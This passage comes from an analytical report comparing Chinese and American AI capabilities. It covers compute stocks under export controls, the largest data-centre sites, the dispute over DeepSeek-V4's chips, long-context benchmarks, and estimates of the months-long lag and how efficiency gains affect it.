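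The scenarios imply that strict enforcement would remove about half of the computing power Chinese firms could otherwise use in 2027. That fits ChinaTalk's count, in which rented and smuggled chips make up 52% of the total. But customs officers can't confiscate chips that are already in China, so most of the loss would have to come from ending rentals and stopping new chips from arriving.

The fast-growth case seems generous. In Epoch AI's optimistic calculation, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Other Chinese chip designers would add to that, but Nvidia's output will presumably keep growing after 2028. To reach 20% of the American stock with domestic chips alone, China would probably have to exceed that optimistic projection.

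Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely take an inconsistent course between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either. It argues that the deal in the first scenario would also need strict enforcement, because Chinese companies have little reason to rent chips through supervised American clouds while smugglers and unsupervised data centres offer the same ones.

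### The largest sites

A training run needs its chips in one place, or at least on one very fast network, so a country's total computing power does not determine how large a model anyone there can train. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the power available to their computers. The entry for the Chinese site in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

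| Site | Main company | Power (MW) | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | – |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 946 | about 1.2 million |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | – |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

The order of the largest sites is uncertain. In another data set, Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects four out of five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

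Epoch AI found that Horinger has 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2, and the figure for Colossus 2 is calculated from that percentage. Horinger has 14% to 18% as much electricity, a higher percentage because Huawei's older chips need two to two and a half times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. China can build power plants quickly, so the extra electricity is more an expense than a hard limit.

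Horinger's 81,000 H100e would have been enough for the world record in August 2024. Since then the record has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's site should grow to 141,000 H100e in early 2028, a level the largest American site passed around the start of 2025.

China may have larger sites that researchers have not found. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers about 44% of the world's AI computing power, and most of its sites are American. Chinese companies also rent large sites abroad, such as the one in Johor.

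These sites are not necessarily single training clusters, because operators often divide a data centre among many jobs and customers, and the buildings may not share a network fast enough for one training run. Companies seldom publish how many chips they use in a run. As of July 2025, the runs Huawei had disclosed on its own chips used only several thousand of them, according to Blablová and Rahman.

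### What one laboratory can use

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the H800s China bought legally and less than 0.1% of the national total in early 2026. On paper, Horinger has about 40 times as much computing power as that cluster. The cluster's size therefore reflected DeepSeek's access to chips much more than China's total supply.

China's chips are spread over dozens of developers, and cloud companies and online retailers need many of them for other work. America's chips are spread out too, and Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories probably do not use most of the world's AI computing power. But OpenAI and Anthropic have the income and funding to increase their share quickly, and they can rent from several cloud companies at once. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as those two, according to Epoch AI. Even without export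 controls, most Chinese laboratories could not pay for a site like New Carlisle.

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American computing power was roughly 10 to 100 times as large as China's. He saw a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

The low end of Lin's range is plausible for some comparisons. Colossus 2 has 14 times the computing power of Horinger, and Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei this year. But 10 times is too high for the countries' total stocks of computing power, and none of the estimates supports 100. Lin's figure may better describe the gap in the chips that laboratories have left for research after serving customers, which a model developer would notice most.

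Lin may also have had a motive to stress the shortage. That same month, Washington was moving to allow H200 sales to China, and Beijing was deciding how many to let in. Alibaba wanted the chips, and a warning that China was falling behind would have helped its case with both governments. This is a reason to give more weight to the counts than to Lin's remarks, though the remarks may still be true.

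### The dispute over DeepSeek-V4's hardware

DeepSeek-V4 is the leading example of a million-token model from a company short of chips. If DeepSeek used smuggled latest-generation chips, V4 is weaker evidence that good engineering can replace good hardware.

A US official said that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and GB300. Other reports name H800s and Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said at the release in April that it had optimised V4 for Ascend, but Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that this settles little. Reuters reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training, but that could mean only the later stages, which take less computing power, and Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips. Hugging Face found that DeepSeek has not disclosed any training on Ascend chips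 in its model cards or technical reports. V3's report, by contrast, gave the type and number of chips and the hours used.

DeepSeek is unlikely to have used only Ascend chips, given its earlier trouble with them. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software has improved since, and Meituan has trained a large model on Chinese chips, so a second attempt could have gone better.

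Estimates of China's national stock don't show which chips DeepSeek used either, because V4-Pro needed so few. At the speeds calculated earlier for H800s and GB300s, pre-training it in 60 days would take about 5,500 H800s or 1,900 Blackwell chips. It would take at least 7,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, if they reached the same fraction of their rated speed as the H800s. These numbers are equal to 5% of the H800s that China bought legally and about 1% of the 910Cs that Huawei had made. The Blackwell chips would cost around $75 million, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in one quarter of 2025. DeepSeek could plausibly have obtained enough of any of the three. It most likely used Nvidia chips for most of the pre-training and Ascend chips for some of the later work, but it is unclear whether the Nvidia chips were older ones bought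 legally or newer ones that were smuggled.

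## How far Chinese models trail, on long context and overall

Whatever chips DeepSeek used, V4-Pro accepts as much text at once as competing American models. So do the main Chinese models released after it.

| Model | Developer | Advertised context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 1 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | more than 272,000 |
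| MiniMax-M4 | MiniMax | 1 million |
| Qwen4-Max (preview) | Alibaba | 1 million |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 1 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 1 million |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1 million |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1 million |

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the figure for Opus 5, along with a limit of 128,000 tokens on each answer the model writes. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is the length above which OpenAI charges more, so its context window must be larger.

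### Advertised and effective length

A model can overlook much of a text that fits within its advertised context window. Researchers therefore also use the term effective context length, meaning the longest text on which a model does a task about as well as on a short one. This length depends on the task. A model may be able to find a date anywhere in a million-token text but lose track of an argument in a much shorter one.

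Leading models almost always find a single sentence planted in a long text, so that test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is harder because the text contains many similar passages. The model reads a long conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing and repeats some requests word for word, such as a request for a poem about a particular animal. It then has to reproduce one of the pieces, such as the third poem about that animal. The score measures how closely the answer matches the original, so the model needs both the right poem and its exact wording.

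CorpusQA tests models on questions about a large collection of documents. The answers depend on facts scattered across many of them, so finding one passage isn't enough. This kind of task is closer to what an analyst would want from a million-token window.

Long agent tasks test the context window indirectly, as it fills with the agent's own commands and their results. These tasks most resemble real use, but an agent can fail for many reasons besides a poor grasp of the context. They also rarely fill a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek-AI allowed V4 at most 500 steps and 512,000 tokens when testing it as a programming agent, so those scores don't measure how well it uses the second half of its window.

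### Scores at a million tokens

DeepSeek-AI ran MRCR and CorpusQA at a million tokens on its own models and two American ones.

| Score at a million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 92.9 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| CorpusQA | 71.7 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 53.8 |

V4-Pro scored 9 to 10 points below Anthropic's model and 7 to 8 points above Google's. DeepSeek-AI had an interest in the outcome, but it reran both rival models so that all three were tested with the same settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is missing because too many requests to it failed.

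On MRCR, V4's performance declines visibly beyond 128,000 tokens, so by a strict standard its effective context length on this task is about an eighth of its one-million-token window. Both V4 models still outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro at one million tokens.

The scores also depend on how long the model reasons before it answers. Without reasoning, V4-Pro's MRCR score drops from 83.5 to 44.7 and its CorpusQA score from 62.0 to 35.6. Using a long context well therefore takes extra computation with each request, which puts a company with few chips to serve its users at a disadvantage.

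Model size seems to matter less for long context than for recalling facts. V4-Flash has about a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters but trails it by only 5 points on MRCR and 1.5 on CorpusQA. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts from memory, it trails by 24 points. Finding information in a text evidently requires a smaller model than recalling it from memory, so a developer with a modest training budget can do comparatively well at long context.

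Both sides have since replaced the models in this comparison. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that none of the 35 benchmark results Moonshot AI published for Kimi K3 in July covers long context. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from agent tasks.

The British and American governments' AI testing centres ran Kimi K3 through a simulated cyberattack in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and it trailed the leading American models. The model has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The testers allowed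 100 million tokens per attempt, far more than any model can hold in its context at once.

The gap was also wide on two tests that the company Artificial Analysis introduced in October. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a test of independent research, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13%. On a test of realistic software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and V4.1-Flash scored 28%, the best result of any open model at the time. V4.1-Flash is a small model, so these scores probably overstate the gap between the two countries' best models.

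### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The most detailed estimate of the overall lag comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested V4-Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields and published the results on May 1.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
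| PortBench (private) | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract visual patterns | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| FrontierScience | expert science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition maths | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
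| PUMaC 2024 | competition maths | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | competition maths | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall score | | 1,260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

For the overall score, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

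p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks, then put ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4-Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

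CAISI estimated the gap in months by plotting scores against release dates, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It fitted one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones. The Chinese line reaches a given score about eight months after the American one. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Most of the gap comes from three benchmarks. V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles, and by an average of 4 points on the other six. CAISI weights the five fields equally, so the first three benchmarks account for half the weight in this set of nine, while the three maths competitions together account for a fifth.

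Even so, the result isn't an artefact of the weighting. The maths tests can't show much of a gap because all four models score at least 90% on them. The same weak spots also appeared in a September 2025 evaluation, in which CAISI found that DeepSeek-V3.1 trailed the best American model most in software engineering and hacking.

### Objections to the evaluation

CAISI keeps PortBench private, so outsiders can't check it, and the ARC Prize Foundation restricts access to this version of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI also has a stake in the results. It belongs to the same department as BIS, and the Commerce Secretary presented the September 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates".

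But private tests have an important advantage, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. On the public benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its report, V4-Pro looks about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it only two months behind. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before it had any results. It also ran V4-Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to rule out a faulty set-up.

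The difference between two months and eight could mean that DeepSeek tuned its model to well-known tests, or that CAISI's tests happen to cover its weak points. Both are probably true to some extent. The hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks. CAISI also gave all models the same token budget in agent tasks. That is fair in one sense, but DeepSeek's tokens are cheap, so V4-Pro could have worked longer than an expensive rival if spending had been equal instead.

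In CAISI's cost comparison, DeepSeek's flagship V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on five of seven benchmarks. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI had excluded American models that were much weaker or charged much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison is therefore useful only for deciding what to buy when a customer needs no more than this level of ability. V4-Pro would have been much cheaper than the strongest American models, but it could not have done all the work they can do.

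Cost comparisons also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. In May 2026, DeepSeek's 75% price cut would have made V4-Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks. By December, American models had partly regained the cost advantage. Huxiu reports that Z.ai's new GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher.

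### Why a gap of 3% can mean eight months

Some measures show almost no gap. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead on public leaderboards at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that the gap was 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

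These percentages depend on where a scale's zero is set, which is often arbitrary. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number using much the same statistics as CAISI, and on its scale GPT-5 has 150 points. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model had 145.3 points and the best American one 154.0, a gap of 6%, according to Epoch AI. On CAISI's scale, V4-Pro is 37% below GPT-5.5. Yet the lag in time was about eight months in both cases. On the ECI, OpenAI's o3 had passed the best Chinese score of 2025 in April of that year.

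The leaderboard figures are compatible with CAISI's finding, though they show that many users would notice little difference. On leaderboards where people vote on answers to everyday questions, a model gains little from being able to work for 20 hours on a difficult task.

### Other estimates in months

DeepSeek-AI rates V4-Pro more modestly than its own benchmark results suggest. In its report, it places the model's reasoning slightly below that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and concludes that it is about three to six months behind the best models. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

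Epoch AI also compares open models with closed ones. This gap is not the same as the one between Chinese and US models, although most of the strongest open models are Chinese. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI measured in October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same four-month figure from Mozilla for Chinese open models.

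Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on the public leaderboard Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

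scaling01 shows how much the answer depends on the measure. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, with an estimated 155.5 points. (This is scaling01's own calculation from early results.) At the time, agent tasks and short programming tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was very good at both. The ECI also covers difficult mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

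The estimated lag also depends on how the months are counted. The figures above compare Kimi K3 with the American models just below and just above it. When scaling01 instead fits trend lines through many models, the lag is 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. A single lucky release affects a trend line less, but a real change also takes longer to show up in it.

| Period | Source | Comparison | Lag (months) |
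|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro, reasoning tests | 3 to 6 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | V4-Pro, nine benchmarks | about 8 |
| January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | open and closed models, ECI | 4 on average |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |

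Other estimates of the gap are less precise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind (Chan, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimates a gap of 3 to 12 months in a report translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

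All of these measures count only models that outsiders can test, so Chinese models probably lag the best models inside American companies by longer than the published figures suggest. For example, Anthropic's employees had access to its Mythos Preview model from February 2026. By scaling01's estimate, it would have scored about 161 on the ECI, roughly the level that the public Fable 5 reached in June. Chinese companies also test their models before release, so the published figures may understate the lag by less than this example suggests.

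### Is the lag growing?

The lag shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. Headlines announcing the end of the gap tend to appear right after a release. The Decoder covered CAISI's finding on V4-Pro under the opposite headline, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, although CAISI's trend lines show a fairly steady gap of about eight months.

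Since July, American models have moved ahead quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points on the ECI in November, five more than GPT-6 Astra, the previous leader. Kimi K3's estimated 155.5 is 18.5 points lower. By early December, nine to ten months had passed since American models reached Kimi K3's level in February or March.

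This is an upper estimate of the lag, since the newest Chinese models are better than Kimi K3. If they score two or three points higher, they are about level with GPT-5.5, which was available by the end of April, and so a little over seven months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months, which fits with this range of seven to ten months.

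The gap in points should not be converted directly into months. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 18.5 points would take 16 months, but American developers did it in eight or nine. Scores also change as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than it had in November. Three points equal two and a half months of progress at the average rate.

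The Artificial Analysis index also shows the gap widening since the autumn. The best American model led by 12 points in late October and by 18 on December 8, when Fable 5.2 scored 65 and MiniMax-M4 scored 47. Over that period, the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places, according to Huxiu. This is more worrying for the Chinese developers because MiniMax and Z.ai had both released new flagships that month, when the gap should have been at its narrowest.

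Huxiu's comparison of the 18-point gap with a 4-point gap in January is unreliable because Artificial Analysis replaced its index in October. Questions with unpublished content now make up 60% of the weight, up from 45%, and four complex agent tasks account for 55%. Some of the growth since January therefore comes from a harder test that Chinese models do worse on. The gap's six-point growth since October was measured on the same version of the index and reflects real changes in the models.

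The lag has probably grown since July, from about five months to between seven and ten. There is no clear trend over a longer period, since the lag was about eight months at the end of 2025 and has averaged seven since 2023. Three American companies released new models within a few weeks in November, so the recent increase may partly reverse when Moonshot AI and DeepSeek release their next large models.

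### Is the gap smaller on long context?

The advertised windows and the table of million-token scores suggest that Chinese models trail by less on long context than overall. In the table, V4-Pro sits between two American models that were only about two months old, while CAISI puts the overall gap at eight months. This comparison may not be enough to show that Chinese developers are much closer on long context.

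But the million-token scores come from DeepSeek, and V4-Pro consistently looks better in DeepSeek's tests than in CAISI's. A fairer comparison uses DeepSeek's figures for everything. On the 18 other benchmarks where DeepSeek reports percentage scores for both V4-Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, V4-Pro is ahead on eight and never more than five points behind on the rest. Its worst results against Opus 4.6 are on the two long-context tests, where it trails by 9 to 10 points.

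V4-Pro beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on MRCR and CorpusQA, and its lead is larger on only one other benchmark, a maths test. So in April DeepSeek was ahead of Google and behind Anthropic on long context, in both cases by a wider margin than on most other tests. Since Anthropic had the best long-context scores of the models tested, DeepSeek was, if anything, further behind the frontier on long context than on the other tests in its own report.

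In April, V4-Pro still had not matched what Anthropic offered in February, so the lag was at least two months. The two tests alone do not set an upper limit.

The gap is wider still when a model has to act on what it has read. Kimi K3 has a million-token window and came within a few months of the American models on general indexes, but it got little more than half as far as they did in the simulated attack. Such tasks also require hacking or research skill, so they can't isolate the effect of context. But whether the shortfall comes from context or skill matters little to a customer who wants an agent to work alone for a day. Chinese developers have matched the length of the American windows and come fairly close at finding information in them, but long independent work remains one of their weakest areas.

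## Whether cost-efficient training narrows the gap

A Chinese developer that can't get more chips can try to use its existing ones more efficiently. The best-known evidence that this works is DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.576 million for training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates this figure by multiplying GPU-hours by $2, the assumed hourly rental price of an H800.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
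|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

According to the report, the total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. Training V3 occupied its cluster for eight weeks, and renting the cluster for a full year at the same rate would have cost $36 million. That is probably closer to what DeepSeek spent on computing to develop V3, since a laboratory uses the other ten months for experiments and failed runs.

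SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total. That figure covers years of work on many models and assumes DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which DeepSeek has not confirmed.

The cost of the final run is still useful for comparing models if the same method is used for all of them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 150 times as much as V3. At V3's speed per chip and $2 per chip-hour, Grok 4 would have cost about $800 million. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese run in Luong's comparison, would have cost about $24 million. So V3 was cheap mainly because its training run was small, though it is impressive that DeepSeek got such a good model from a run that size.

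### Effective compute

Researchers combine chips and methods in one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the number of FLOP an older method would need to do the work of one FLOP today. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, based on multiplying yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more hardware spending and 3 for better algorithms.

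Suppose American developers have seven times as much physical compute as Chinese ones, roughly the ratio between the two countries' installed chips. If both sides use the same methods, the gap in effective compute is also 7. If a Chinese laboratory then finds a method that cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third, the gap falls to 7/3, or about 2.3. The gap stays narrower only until American developers adopt the method too. It then returns to 7, although both sides can train better models on the same chips than before.

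New methods keep arriving, so a developer can hold a lasting advantage if rivals always copy late. If Chinese developers triple their efficiency every year and American developers copy each method after d years, the Chinese efficiency advantage stays at a factor of 3ᵈ.

| Delay before American developers copy | Chinese advantage in efficiency | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 7 |
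| 3 months | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 3 | 2.3 |
| 21 months | 6.8 | 1.0 |

If computing power grows tenfold a year, a sevenfold gap equals about ten months of growth and a fourfold gap about seven. A six-month lead in methods that narrowed the gap from sevenfold to fourfold would therefore save Chinese developers about three months.

The yearly factor of 3 is uncertain. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. With a six-month delay in copying, a factor of 2 would leave the gap at 4.9, a factor of 6 would cut it to 2.9, and a factor of 60 would close it.

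The table also assumes that American developers discover nothing themselves. If they made all the discoveries and Chinese developers copied them six months later, the gap would grow from 7 to 12. This case deserves at least as much attention as the one in the table, because American companies publish little about their methods while DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals publish a lot.

Published methods spread within months. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and by November Fan and colleagues at Nvidia could train a shortened version of V4-Pro up to 1.31 times as fast as with a carefully tuned older recipe. Their free software works best on Nvidia's newest hardware, so an American company can train a V4-like model more efficiently than most developers in China. Luong describes a similar spread after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 helped popularise large mixture-of-experts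 models and step-by-step reasoning, which are now standard in leading models.

### Reasons to expect a narrower gap

Chinese models have done better than their training compute alone would predict. Grok 4 used 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that ratio would put Chinese developers 18 months behind. At the end of 2025 the measured lag was about eight months, which corresponds to a 4.6-fold gap in effective compute, so something other than training compute made up for the remaining factor of about 7.

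Better methods are one possible explanation, but Grok 4's training may have used compute less efficiently than that of other American models. Chinese developers may also have tuned their models to well-known tests or trained them on the outputs of American ones.

Diminishing returns are another reason a large gap in compute can produce a small gap in performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studies 809 language models and finds that ten times as much training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.79. Seven times as much compute therefore almost doubles the odds. That would raise a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 90% to about 95%, a difference many users would hardly notice.

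Users would notice a 5-point difference in accuracy on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of its attempts. At 95%, it finishes about a third. The difference is usually smaller in practice because real agents can correct some of their mistakes. Still, extra computing power can bring diminishing returns on single questions without doing so on a day's work. This may partly explain why Chinese models trail furthest on long agent tasks.

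Efficiency gains help most with reaching a fixed level of ability. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute required to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers. A developer whose chip supply never grew would still become much more capable over time. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) models this case, and one example uses a historical rate of one efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, a constant set of chips provides as much effective compute in four years as it would in 13 years without efficiency gains. American developers get the same improvement on a growing number of chips, so they stay ahead, but everyone needs far less compute to reach the level that was at the frontier a few years ago.

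Open publication should also save Chinese developers some of their scarce compute. When DeepSeek describes an attention design along with its failures, Z.ai doesn't have to repeat the experiments. American companies that keep their methods secret probably repeat a lot of each other's work. Luong argues that this openness lets Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips.

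Long context is the best example of a hardware problem that better design largely solved. V4-Pro's cache is a fiftieth of the size that a common older design would need. No chip in Nvidia's range has 50 times as much memory as the H800, so better chips could not have achieved the same gain. It also helped that users want only a fixed amount of context. Once a model can handle a million tokens, most users gain little from ten million, so extra hardware no longer gives a visible advantage in window size. However, a company with seven times as much memory can still serve seven times as many of these users with the same design.

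### Experiments need compute too

Developing efficient methods also takes chips, though historically not many. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much hardware the original researchers needed to develop 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. About half would have been possible on eight H100s or fewer. Nine required hardly any training because they only compute the same result in a better way. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

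The estimates count only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later checks that a method still works in a large model. The compute needed for a typical innovation is also rising 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to take 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding those that need hardly any compute. The cluster that trained V3 would need 17 days for that, so it could handle about 20 such projects a year if it did nothing else. China as a whole has plenty of chips for this work, but a start-up has to choose between testing ideas, training its next model and serving customers.

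A developer with a large cluster may also gain more from the same idea than one with a small cluster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM by training small versions of both with different amounts of compute. To match the Transformer's performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute in the smallest runs and 29 times as much at a more demanding level of performance. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large training budget in 2023, the switch to the Transformer alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Most of the other improvements tested helped small and large models about equally, and none of these saved much compute.

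Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations together yield a gain of about 20-fold for a developer with 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold for one with the 2023 budget. Averaged over that range, a developer with seven times as much compute as a rival gains about twice as much from the same innovations, so a sevenfold gap in physical compute would become about a 14-fold gap in effective compute.

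That is probably too pessimistic for China today. Most of the effect comes from the Transformer, which developers in both countries adopted years ago. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. The study also covers nothing invented after 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates from test results that efficiency grows about fivefold a year, but reports that there is too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale. The savings from DeepSeek's attention designs grow with the length of the text, which helps anyone who serves long contexts, regardless of cluster size.

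Scale can also affect which ideas a developer discovers. DeepSeek tests its ideas on small models first, so it may discard some that help only in large models and that a rival with more computing power would keep. But a shortage of computing power also changes what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress mostly favoured large scales but suggests that researchers under a lasting limit might find methods that make ever better use of small training runs. DeepSeek's record on memory fits that suggestion.

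Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 77% of the score of the best model in their earliest period and 88% in their latest, which ends in March 2025. Between those periods, shared progress in methods was worth a factor of 7.5, while they estimate that the top models' compute grew by a factor of almost 5,000.

The figure of 5,000 looks too high. The earlier model, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If the later one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, took no more than Grok 4, the increase was at most 600-fold. That is still far more than 7.5, so it remains true that efficiency lets a developer match earlier frontier models with less compute, but the best models at any given time have mostly come from the developers that used the most compute.

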